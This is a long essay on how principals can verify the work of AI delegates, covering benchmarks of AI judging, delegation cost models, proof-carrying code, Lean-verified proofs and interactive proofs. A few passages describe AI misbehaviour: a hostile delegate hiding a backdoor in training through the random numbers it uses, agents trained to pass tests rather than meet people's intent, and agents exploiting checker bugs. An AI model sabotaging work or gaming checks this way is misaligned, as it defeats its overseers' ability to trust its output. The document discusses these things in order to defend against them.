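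The two sides disagree less about work by a hostile delegate. Leike concedes that such work may be much harder to evaluate. In his example, an AI system plants a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who has never heard of the technique would miss it. If reviewers can't run code because they suspect it is dangerous, Leike thinks rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he claimed only that evaluation is easier for "a lot of tasks that we care about", including alignment research.

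Recent work on programming agents gives Wentworth's side some support. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that verifying these agents' solutions has become harder than producing them. People rarely state everything they want, so any test measures only part of it, and training an agent to pass the test widens the gap between passing and doing what people want.

### Can AI models judge research proposals?

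*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested one part of Leike's plan directly by asking AI models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals written by an AI model. Four experienced researchers scored each set of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

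The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so its score is barely distinguishable from guessing but clearly below the human figure. Almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance despite ranking among the best models on general tests of agents.

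If judges erred independently, a majority vote that matches the labels 90% of the time would need about 41 judges that each match them 60% of the time, but only five that each match them 77% of the time. Models with similar training are unlikely to err independently, so even 41 might not be enough.

The human result is also weaker than it first appears, because Baig and colleagues selected the comparisons partly for being clear. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Discussion and a restriction to strong confidence raised this to 68%, and keeping only pairs with a wide gap in scores raised it to 77%. A reader commenting on *TASTE* also doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with experts, who may have preferred the worse research.

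Part of the models' difficulty may come from comparing proposals that answer the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models then give too much weight to how closely each proposal answers it. On 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%.

### When does a principal delegate, and when does it check?

A low cost ratio doesn't guarantee that a principal will check. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a worker chooses between doing a task by hand, delegating it to an AI system without checking, and delegating it with checking effort *s*. The expected cost of delegating is

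cost(*s*) = *C*_AI + *C*_check(*s*) + (1 − *p*_AI) × φ(*s*) × *C*_hand

The first two terms are the costs of running the AI system and of checking its output. The third is the cost of redoing the task by hand, multiplied by the probability that the AI system makes an error, 1 − *p*_AI, and the probability that the check catches that error, φ(*s*). Omitting the third term would understate the cost of checking, because the task must still be redone when the check catches an error.

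In the illustration from the first section, the AI system succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A success instead of a failure is worth 14 units to the worker, so the worker's higher success rate is worth 1.4 units. Running the AI system is free, effort *s* costs *s* units, and a worker with checking skill α catches a share φ(*s*) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*) of errors. The gain from delegating, compared with working by hand, is then

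*C*_hand − 1.4 + 0.35 × (10.5 − *C*_hand) × φ(*s*) − *s*

The table applies this formula to six workers, each of whom chooses the most profitable option.

| Cost by hand | Checking skill α | Best choice | Checking effort | Errors caught | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.24 | Work by hand | – | – | 75% |
| 1.25 | 0.26 | Delegate and check | 0.57 | 23% | 71% |
| 1.35 | 0.15 | Work by hand | – | – | 75% |
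| 1.45 | 0.15 | Delegate unchecked | 0 | 0% | 65% |
| 1.50 | 0.15 | Delegate unchecked | 0 | 0% | 65% |
| 1.50 | 0.17 | Delegate and check | 0.10 | 3% | 66% |

When doing the task by hand costs 1.25, a small rise in checking skill from 0.24 to 0.26 moves the worker from doing the whole task to delegating it. The switch is abrupt because delegating is worse than working by hand unless the worker also does a substantial amount of checking. When the cost by hand is 1.50, a worker with low skill delegates without checking, and checking effort rises smoothly from zero as skill increases. The choice between working by hand and delegating unchecked depends on whether the cost by hand exceeds 1.4, the value of the worker's higher success rate, and not on checking skill.

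In the first flip, the worker with better checking skill delegates, and the chance of success falls from 75% to 71%. To match the 75% achieved by hand, this worker would have to catch 38% of the AI system's errors. That would take 1.18 units of effort, more than the model's maximum of 1 and nearly as much as the 1.25 units needed to do the task by hand. A better AI system can also lower the chance of success. If the system's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a worker with little checking skill who needs 1.25 units of effort to do the task by hand switches to delegating without checking, and the chance of success falls from 75% to 70%.

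These numbers are illustrative, but Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays. From the time spent with and without AI assistance, they infer that checking took about 62% as long as reading the X-rays unaided. They also estimate that checking caught 9% of the AI system's errors. That estimate is fragile because it rests on a difference of one case. The clinician was right on 15 cases with assistance, and the AI system alone was right on 14.

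In a chain of agents, a small change in the price of computation or in how well an agent checks work could lead that agent to add a hand-off or drop a check. A principal further up the chain might not notice, because the agent would still return a result in the usual form.

### Will the cost of checking keep up with the cost of doing?

Catalini and colleagues apply a similar comparison to the whole economy. They write the cost of automating a task *i* as

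cost to automate = *H*_*i* / (*K* × (*A* + *P*))

where *H*_*i* measures how much information the task requires, *K* is the amount of computation available, and *A* and *P* are public and proprietary knowledge. If computation doubles, the cost halves. Their cost to verify, which the first section described, depends on the wage and experience of a human checker and on how long the truth takes to emerge, so more computation doesn't reduce it.

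A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than the human wage, and can afford to verify the work when verification costs no more than a budget set by the task's value. These two conditions divide work into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

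Suppose a task costs 400 units to automate and 300 to verify, while the wage is 100 and the verification budget is 200. Automation costs more than the wage and verification exceeds the budget, so the task starts in the Pure Tacit Zone. If computation grows eightfold, automating the task costs 50 and it moves into the Runaway Risk Zone, where a firm profits by using AI agents whose work it can't afford to check. If the task cost only 10 to verify, the same growth would move it from the Human Artisan Zone to the Safe Industrial Zone. Catalini and colleagues think this explains why the first popular AI products were for chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which people can check in seconds.

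The "measurability gap" measures the danger as the share of tasks that AI agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify, but it can understate the problem. If 30% of tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone and another 30% are in the Human Artisan Zone, the gap is zero, even though firms could profitably automate 30% of tasks without being able to check the results.

The model's central premise is that verification remains tied to human time. This is partly true by definition, because Catalini and colleagues reclassify a check as ordinary execution once it becomes measurable, as when a programmer writes a unit test. Better automated checking could not refute a premise defined this way, but it could shrink the work left for people until that work was no longer a limit.

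When Baig and colleagues tested models on judging research proposals, the models did worse than the experts. But AI can also help human checkers get more done in the same amount of time. Leike cites an experiment in which people found 50% more flaws with the help of a model's critiques. Some delays, such as the wait to confirm a sales forecast, would remain even if AI did all the checking.

Catalini and colleagues also warn that using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence" because the systems share blind spots. Suppose 80% of a delegate's results are correct, and the principal believes that an AI checker catches 90% of faults and never rejects correct work. The principal will then think a result that passes is 98% likely to be correct. But if the checker misses the half of all faults that lie in a shared blind spot and catches 90% of the rest, it catches only 45% overall, and the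 true likelihood is 88%. The principal is overconfident, but a result that passes is still more likely to be correct than an unchecked one.

The AI check does harm when it replaces a better one. A human reviewer who caught 80% of faults would have raised the figure to 95%. A principal who switched to the AI checker would therefore feel safer while accepting more than twice as many faulty results. Testing the checker on work with planted faults could reveal the problem, but only for the kinds of fault that testers think to plant.

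## Can the delegate supply a proof with its work?

If the delegate can prove that its work meets the specification, the principal doesn't have to guess which faults a checker will miss. Every step in a formal proof follows from axioms or earlier steps by a fixed rule of logic, so a short program can check the whole proof by testing each step against those rules. Finding a proof may require a long search, but checking it doesn't.

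### Proof-carrying code

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied this idea to programs from untrusted suppliers and called the result proof-carrying code. Its test case was the packet filter, a small program that decides whether an application should receive each packet of data arriving from a network. Filters run fastest inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, but a faulty filter there could overwrite memory that the whole machine depends on.

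The kernel's designer first publishes a safety policy, which for packet filters has four rules. A filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area of memory, and may write only to the scratch area. It may jump only forwards in its own code, which ensures that it finishes, and it must leave certain reserved registers unchanged. A fixed procedure turns the filter's code into a logical formula, the safety predicate, whose truth guarantees that no instruction breaks the rules. The supplier proves the formula and sends the proof with the code. The kernel then derives the formula again from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes it.

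The safety predicate has the form

for all starting values of the registers and memory, *Pre* ⇒ *VC*₀

Here *Pre*, the precondition, lists what the kernel guarantees when it calls the code, and *VC*₀ lists what the code needs to run safely. The procedure builds *VC*₀ by working backwards from the last instruction. In one example, the kernel gives a program access to a table entry containing a tag and a data word. The program may read both, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. It therefore jumps to the end if the tag is zero and otherwise writes a new value. The write instruction adds to *VC*₀ the condition that the data word is writable, and the jump before it limits this condition to cases where the tag is not zero. The precondition guarantees this, so a proof exists. Without the jump, *VC*₀ would require the data word to be writable whatever the tag, which could not be proved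 from the precondition.

Altering the code in transit also changes the formula that must be proved, so the original proof normally no longer matches. If the altered program still passes the check, it still obeys the policy.

Necula and Lee wrote four filters and measured how long their proofs took to check on a 175-MHz computer.

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Time to check the proof |
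|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 1.71 ms |

Producing each proof took about 5 to 10 seconds, at least 2,000 times as long as checking it. The kernel checks a proof only once, and the filter then runs at full speed. The usual alternative in 1996 was an interpreter that checked each instruction as it ran, which made filters about ten times slower. Compared with the interpreter, the TCP filter made up the time spent on the proof after 1,200 packets. This took 10,500 packets compared with a filter in Modula-3, a safe programming language, and 28,000 compared with software fault isolation, which inserts extra checks around memory operations. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took less than half a minute.

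### Why the supplier no longer matters

A digital signature is faster to check than a proof, but a supplier can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one, as Necula and Lee point out in *Performance Comparisons*, the part of their paper that reports these timings. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code*, published the following year, adds that even trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. If the program comes with a proof, the recipient has to trust only its own safety policy and checker. The checker in the packet-filter system took about five pages of C code.

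The length of the delegation chain behind the code therefore doesn't affect the verdict. The kernel runs the same check whether one programmer wrote the filter or a lead agent passed the job down through ten others, one of them hostile. The same is true of mathematics, including OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which came from a very large team of agents.

In the chain model with *p* = 0.95, ten hand-offs produce a faulty result about 40% of the time. If the delegates must supply a proof of correctness, the checker rejects those results and the principal has to ask again. This takes more time and computation, but the faults don't make the accepted result less safe.

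### Who writes the specification and the proof?

Proof-carrying code makes the recipient's job easy by leaving the supplier the harder job of generating a proof. Necula and Lee call this the main practical difficulty. Their proof-finding program sometimes got stuck until a programmer supplied a missing fact of arithmetic, such as that a number greater than 0 is also at least 0. The filters contained no loops. For a program with loops, someone also has to state an invariant for each one, a condition that stays true every time the loop repeats.

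The operating-system kernel seL4 shows how much work a much larger proof used to take. Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and took 2.2 person-years to design and write. The proof that the code meets its specification took about 20 person-years, including work on tools and libraries. That is roughly nine times the effort of the kernel itself, and few organisations would put that much work into ordinary software.

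*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) gives a similar figure for mathematics. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. AI has since greatly reduced the human labour. In September 2025, an AI system that formalised the prime number theorem still needed human help whenever it got stuck. A year later, Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines produced in 11 days. Comparing 11 days with 20 work-years sets calendar time against labour and leaves out the cost of computation, but the change is too large to be explained by this. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to formally verify their own results.

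These recent proofs use Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs that a computer can check. Lean's kernel is the small program that accepts or rejects each proof.

There is less evidence for software. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the development of a verified program that checks Lean proofs. In July 2026, Breitner asked Claude for a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory. After a few weeks this approach turned out to be too slow, but it produced a useful tool for building verified checkers. By November, Breitner had finished con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false result. Another project to verify a Lean checker had already been running for years.

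However, most software lacks a specification as clear as a proof checker's. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging website written entirely in Lean. The developer proved a few properties, but most of the work was ordinary engineering, and test suites defined what the site had to do. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, combines proof and testing for Cedar, its language for deciding who may access what. According to Lean's website, AWS proves security properties of a model of Cedar, then tests whether the production code, which the proof doesn't cover, agrees with the model on the same inputs.

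In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lorica (2026) interviewed Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, about the growing importance of specifications. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, most of the remaining human effort goes into deciding what to prove.

### How long did the Riemann hypothesis proof take to check?

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found jointly with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At five minutes a page, one person would need about ten years of full-time work to read them.

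Computers took much less time. On the day of the release, Sutherland compiled every file and had Lean's kernel recheck them all (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A separately written checker, nanoda, accepted the full proof in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 processor threads, and Breitner's con-leche took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64. The Lean and Mathlib communities published the official certification, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same proof file.

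Some checkers gave no verdict at first. Older versions of con-leche and a related program declined the proof because they didn't support one construction in it. Another checker reached its step limit on five files, then accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. Failures like these delay a correct result but don't cause a checker to accept a false one.

Hardware requirements also limit who can check a proof. Sutherland's full procedure needs about 100 GB of memory. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He could compile it only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB. A principal that depends on its supplier's hardware for the check must still trust the supplier to some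 extent, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary. Dozens of independent runs largely solved this problem for the Riemann proof.

People still had to inspect the statement, which fits in one short definition in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the known zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the definition in Mathlib. The specification therefore came from people with no stake in making this proof pass.

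A supplier could still have altered a definition in the 17 million lines, so that the final theorem looked right but meant something else. Volunteers guarded against this by stating the theorem in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which ruled out a hidden assumption.

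On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran it through six checkers, and all accepted it after five hours. This took longer than the fastest checks of the original, probably because the run included Lean's own kernel, which uses a single thread. The statements were identical to those in the original, so nobody had to vet them again. A principal can therefore replace a delegate's entire proof without repeating the human part of the check.

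### What Lean code added to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, describing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* as a broad range of new results. Around 45% came with some Lean code. OpenAI warned in the release notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and Buzzard confirms that none of the three had Lean code.

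This is weak evidence that formal proofs catch such errors. All three withdrawals trace back to one mistake, and more than half of the manuscripts had no code, so the mistake could easily have fallen among them by chance. The better reason to expect fewer errors in the formalised papers is that Lean would reject a proof with a wrong sign in a step that mattered.

Code alone doesn't show that a manuscript's main claim is correct. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 for which the code doesn't state the main theorem. One manuscript claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, posed in 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily be misled.

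Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, Buzzard wrote that many of the papers still had not gone through all the necessary tests, though he had no reason to expect failures. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer estimate very roughly that the computation for each result cost $100 to $1,000. At that price, a mathematician's time spent checking that the statements match could become a substantial part of the total cost.

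### Joining proofs along a chain

The withdrawn manuscripts also show how an error spreads when later work relies on earlier work that has no checked proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

Contracts can prevent this. A contract for a piece of work has a precondition, which the delegate may assume, and a postcondition, which it must establish. If {*P*} *A* {*Q*} means that *A*, starting from condition *P*, always ends in condition *Q*, then two pieces join by a simple rule:

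from {*P*} *A* {*Q*} and {*Q*} *B* {*R*}, conclude {*P*} *A* then *B* {*R*}

Necula uses contracts of this kind in both directions. The host guarantees certain conditions when it calls the supplier's code, and the code must establish others before it returns or calls one of the host's functions.

Suppose a lead agent has to write a program that looks up customers in an unsorted list, and it delegates the sorting to another agent. The contract requires the sorted list to be alphabetical and to contain exactly the names in the original. The lead agent proves that its search will find any customer on the original list, provided that the sorting code meets the contract. The delegate proves that the sorting code does meet it. Together these proofs show that the whole program works, and neither agent has to read the other's code. The delegate can also split the sorting among further agents, as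 long as it can prove that its own contract is met whenever theirs are.

If the lead agent forgot to require that the names stay the same, a delegate could meet this weaker contract by returning an empty list, which is trivially in order. But the lead agent could no longer prove that its search finds every customer, because the contract would allow names to disappear. The missing proof would reveal the mistake before anyone used the program. If the contract instead required something impossible, the delegate could not prove that its work met the contract.

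A person therefore needs to inspect only the top specification and the definitions it uses. The contracts below it need no separate vetting, because a complete proof has to derive the top specification from them. The Riemann proof has the same structure. Nobody had to approve the intermediate results in its 175,187 files. Those files are not hand-offs between agents, but the same would be true if each had come from a different agent.

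If every agent in a chain proves its part, the risk of error doesn't have to grow with the number of hand-offs. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the top specification is wrong and a 0.1% chance that the checker accepts a false proof anywhere in the job. The total risk is then about 1.1%, whether the chain has 3 hand-offs or 300. The number of proofs still grows with the amount of work, but an agent that relies on a contract doesn't have to recheck everything below it. The main obstacle is that every agent must be able to prove its part. If one agent supplies only a test or a reviewer's approval, the final guarantee depends on that test or review.

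### What a proof does not cover

A proof can be correct even if the specification is wrong. The packet-filter policy protects the kernel's memory, but a filter that rejects every packet would satisfy it. The proof would show that the filter was safe to run, but not whether it worked.

Small mistakes in a specification are easy to make. Buzzard gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

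for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* ≠ *c*^*n*

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 makes the statement false. A false statement has no valid proof, so the mistake would be discovered when the delegate tried to prove it. A misstatement that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous, because the delegate will succeed in proving the wrong statement.

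Long definitions make such mistakes harder to find. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on around 5,600 lines of essential definitions in Tau Ceti, a library in which people set the direction while AI systems write and review the code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false. Software specifications rarely have this safeguard, because leaving out a requirement makes a program easier to prove correct.

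The checker can also be wrong. Breitner reports a short spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. One bug in the official kernel could have let a false proof through. Developers fixed it four hours after its discovery, according to *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), an account of the Riemann proof by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Some people feared that an AI agent might look for such a bug when it couldn't find a real proof. Breitner had seen agents try this only when asked to.

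Running a proof through several independently written checkers helps because they are unlikely to share a bug. It would not help if Lean's logic itself were flawed, since every checker implements that logic. Con-leche addresses this problem with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false result, assuming standard set theory is sound. Such a proof takes a lot of work, but it covers every later use of the checker. If verifying a checker took 1,000 hours and it then checked 100,000 proofs, that would add 36 seconds per proof.

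Checking a proof can expose the principal to attack. Lean files can contain programs that run when someone compiles them, so Buzzard compiled Anthropic's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do no damage. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran their final checks on an exported proof that contained no executable code.

Many tasks, like the electric bicycle report, have no complete formal specification, so a proof could cover only parts of them, such as the arithmetic. A person may also want an explanation, which a proof doesn't always provide. Two days after the Riemann proof appeared, Rubinstein's draft guide to it ran to 265 pages. The guide relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove, and listed what remained to be written.

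## Can a weak checker verify a long computation?

Suppose the forecasting agent hands another agent a simulation of the bicycle market that takes 10,000 hours of computing time and returns one number. The specification is simple, because the number has to match a particular program's output on particular data. The forecasting agent could check it by rerunning the program or reading a record of every step, but either would take about another 10,000 hours.

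An interactive proof can spare the checker most of the work of rerunning a long computation. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker checker that a claim is true. The checker asks questions, chosen partly at random, and accepts or rejects the claim based on the answers. Completeness means that the checker accepts a true claim with high probability if the prover follows the protocol. Soundness means that the checker accepts a false claim only with small probability, whatever the prover does. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) sets the default probabilities at 2/3 for completeness and 1/3 for soundness, and requires soundness even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

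Repeating a protocol makes its soundness guarantee much stronger. If a protocol accepts a false claim half the time, 20 independent runs will all accept it less than once in a million. Soundness guarantees a minimum detection rate for false claims even when the delegate is deceptive. Measuring how often a checker catches honest mistakes can't provide that guarantee.

### The sum-check protocol

Many efficient proofs of computation rely on the sum-check protocol, which verifies the sum of a polynomial's values without adding them all up. Take the polynomial

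*f*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x*²*y* + *x* + 3*y*

and add its values at the four points where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The values are 0, 3, 1 and 6, so the sum is 10. The table shows the protocol with a prover who correctly claims 10 and with one who claims 11. All arithmetic is modulo 101, meaning that numbers start again from 0 when they reach 101, so the checker has 101 values to choose from in each round.

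| Step | Prover claims 10 | Prover claims 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prover sends a polynomial in *x* | 2*x*² + 2*x* + 3 | 2*x*² + 3*x* + 3 |
| Checker adds its values at 0 and 1 | 3 + 7 = 10 | 3 + 8 = 11 |
| Checker picks *x* = 3 at random and finds its value | 27 | 30 |
| Prover sends a polynomial in *y* | 21*y* + 3 | 24*y* + 3 |
| Checker adds its values at 0 and 1 | 3 + 24 = 27 | 3 + 27 = 30 |
| Checker picks *y* = 4 at random and finds its value | 87 | 99 |
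| Checker computes *f*(3, 4) | 87, so it accepts | 87, so it rejects |

The honest prover's first polynomial is *f*(*x*, 0) + *f*(*x*, 1), which keeps *x* as a variable and sums over *y*. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 10, so a prover who claims 11 would be caught at once if it sent this polynomial, and has to send a different one. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a random *x* will probably fall where they differ. The prover then has to defend a new false claim, that *f*(3, 0) + *f*(3, 1) is 30 when it is really 27, and needs another false polynomial. After the last round no variables remain, and the checker exposes the lie by computing one value of *f* itself.

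The prover escapes only if a random choice happens to fall where the false polynomial agrees with the true one. For *m* variables, with each variable raised to at most the power *d*, Goldwasser and colleagues show that the chance of this is at most

*md* / |*F*|

where |*F*| is the number of values the checker can choose from. Here that is 4/101, or about 4%. Real systems use far larger sets of numbers, which makes the chance negligible.

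With two variables, the checker could have added the four numbers itself. With 30 variables, the sum has more than a billion terms, but the checker still needs only 30 rounds and one value of *f*, while the prover does the rest of the work.

### From a sum to a whole computation

In work first presented in 2008, Goldwasser and colleagues extended this method to general computations. They represent a computation as a circuit, a network of gates arranged in layers. Each gate adds or multiplies two values from the previous layer. The circuit's size *S* is the number of gates, its depth *D* is the number of layers, and *n* is the length of the input.

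The protocol starts from the claimed output and works backwards. The values in each layer define a polynomial, and even one wrong gate changes that polynomial at almost every point. A sum-check reduces a claim about the polynomial's value at one point to claims about two points in the layer before. A further exchange then merges each pair of claims into one, because otherwise the number of claims would double at every layer. The last claim is about the input, which the checker already has, and the checker never computes the values in the layers between.

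The prover's time is polynomial in *S*, and the checker's time is at most

*n* × poly(*D*, log *S*)

where poly means some fixed polynomial. For a circuit with a trillion gates, log₂ *S* is only about 40. A computation that is large but shallow, because most of its steps can run in parallel, is therefore much faster to check than to run. If every step depends on the one before, *D* is close to *S* and the theorem promises no saving.

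The circuit also needs a short, regular description. Otherwise the checker would have to read the whole circuit, which takes as much work as running it. Goldwasser and colleagues let the checker do this reading before it knows the input, but the preparation is good for only one run. Reusing it would void the guarantee of soundness.

Circuit depth is the number of steps that have to happen one after another, however many processors are available. It is different from delegation depth. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 10 layers of additions, while keeping a running total takes 1,023, but one agent can do either at delegation depth 0. A chain of five agents can also carry out a computation whose circuit is very shallow.

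### Passing one proof along a chain

An interactive proof convinces only the checker who asked the questions. If the forecasting agent checks the simulation this way and shows the lead agent a transcript, the lead agent can't tell whether the questions were random or whether the forecasting agent agreed on them beforehand with the agent that ran the simulation. A chain of agents needs a proof that one agent can write down and any other can check.

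The usual solution, the Fiat–Shamir method, replaces the checker's random questions with the output of a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any text into a short, random-looking string. The prover generates each question by hashing the exchange so far, so it can't freely choose the questions. Soundness then holds only against provers with limited computing power, and only if the hash function behaves enough like a random one. Goldwasser and colleagues say that earlier research has made it highly questionable whether any explicit function can fully substitute for a random one.

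In *Incrementally Verifiable Computation or Proofs of Knowledge Imply Time/Space Efficiency* (2008), Valiant asks how to keep a proof of correctness short when many parties run a computation in turn. He imagines a computation that lasts for many generations. Each generation runs it for a lifetime, then hands the next the current state and a proof that everything so far is correct. A complete record of past states could serve as the proof, but it would grow with every generation until nobody had time to read it.

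Valiant's solution is to prove a statement about an earlier proof. At step *t*, the prover shows that

step *t* is correct, and I have seen a valid proof of the first *t* − 1 steps

Checking the earlier proof is a short computation of roughly fixed size, so the new proof does not need to be longer than the old one. The recipient makes only one check, however many steps are in the chain behind it.

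The words "I have seen" matter because these proofs are sound only against provers with limited computing power. False claims also have acceptable proofs, but finding one takes an infeasible amount of computation. Showing that an acceptable proof exists therefore doesn't show that the claim is true. The prover has to show that it had one. Valiant compares this distinction to the difference between being someone who could be convinced of something and being convinced of it.

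*Proof-Carrying Data* (Chiesa, 2010), an MIT master's thesis, extended the idea from one long computation to many parties who exchange messages. Suppose Alice runs a long computation, *y* = *F*(*x*), and publishes *y* with a proof. Bob then computes *z* = *G*(*y*) and produces a proof that *z* = *G*(*F*(*x*)) without rerunning *F*. The size of Bob's proof hardly depends on how much work Alice did.

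The designer of a proof-carrying data system writes a compliance predicate, a program that checks whether the messages a party received, the program it ran and the messages it sent follow the rules. A valid proof shows that every party so far followed them. Nobody has to fix the parties or their tasks in advance, which suits agents that decide how to split a job as they go. The proof is about how a result arose, whereas the proof in proof-carrying code is about what a program will do.

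In the bicycle report, the arithmetic agent would attach a proof that its total is the output of the agreed program on the sales figures. The forecasting agent would run its own program on that total and attach a second proof covering both steps. The lead agent would check only the second proof. Unlike with the signed reports that Tomašev and colleagues propose, it would not have to judge whether the forecasting agent checked the first proof properly, because the forecasting agent could not produce a valid second proof unless the first was valid.

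Chiesa and Tromer (2012), in *Proof-carrying data*, point out that only the last checker has to be trustworthy. If a faulty agent sends a result without a valid proof, the first working agent to receive it will notice. Their scheme required each party to have a device that signed its inputs together with fresh random bits, and they considered the proofs of the time too slow for practical use. Later schemes need no such device, and companies now use nested proofs in blockchain systems.

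### Does the guarantee weaken with depth?

The mathematical argument for a chain's security may limit its depth, meaning the number of proofs nested inside one another, but the length of the final proof doesn't. Nesting depth matches delegation depth more closely than circuit depth does, since each hand-off normally adds one level of nesting. An agent that proves its own work in many small steps also adds levels without delegating.

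To prove security, cryptographers first suppose that a cheating program can produce an acceptable final proof of a false result. A second program, the extractor, uses the cheating program to recover the proof nested inside the final one. Repeating this at each level eventually reaches a single false step with an acceptable proof, which would break the basic proof scheme. Cryptographers assume no feasible program can do that, so the cheating program can't exist.

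Chiesa, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Security Bounds for Proof-Carrying Data from Straightline Extractors*, explain why this argument usually works only for constant depth, meaning a fixed number of levels that doesn't grow with the size of the job. Each extractor can be larger than the program it works on. If a program of size *n* needs an extractor of size *n*^*c*, then after *d* levels the extractor's size is roughly

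*n*^(*c*^*d*)

Suppose *c* is 2, so each level squares the size. If the cheating program has size 1,000, the extractor has size 10^6 after one level, 10^12 after two, 10^24 after three and 10^48 after four. If the basic scheme can resist attackers of size up to 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, the argument holds for three levels and fails at the fourth. If the cheating program has size 10^12, the argument fails at the second level. Often nobody knows *c*, so designers can't calculate a safe depth.

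This is a limit on what cryptographers can prove, and it doesn't give an attacker a way to forge a proof. Campanelli, Fiore and Pancholi write in *When Can We Incrementally Prove Computations of Arbitrary Depth?* (2025, revised June 2026) that it is unclear whether the schemes are insecure at greater depths or the proof techniques are too weak. Designers usually choose a strong enough basic scheme and assume that the nested version is equally secure.

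Chiesa and colleagues prove that this assumption is correct in certain idealised models. In these models, everyone shares an oracle, a random function that they can query but whose workings they can't inspect. The extractor can read the list of queries that a prover made and work out what the prover knew, without running the prover again, so it doesn't grow from level to level. If *κ* is the chance that a cheat defeats the basic scheme, then

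*κ*(nested proofs) ≤ *κ*(basic scheme)

for a chain of any size or depth. Earlier results in these models multiplied the error by the number of proofs *N*. With an error of 2^−100 and a million proofs, the earlier bound gives about 2^−80, while the new one stays at 2^−100.

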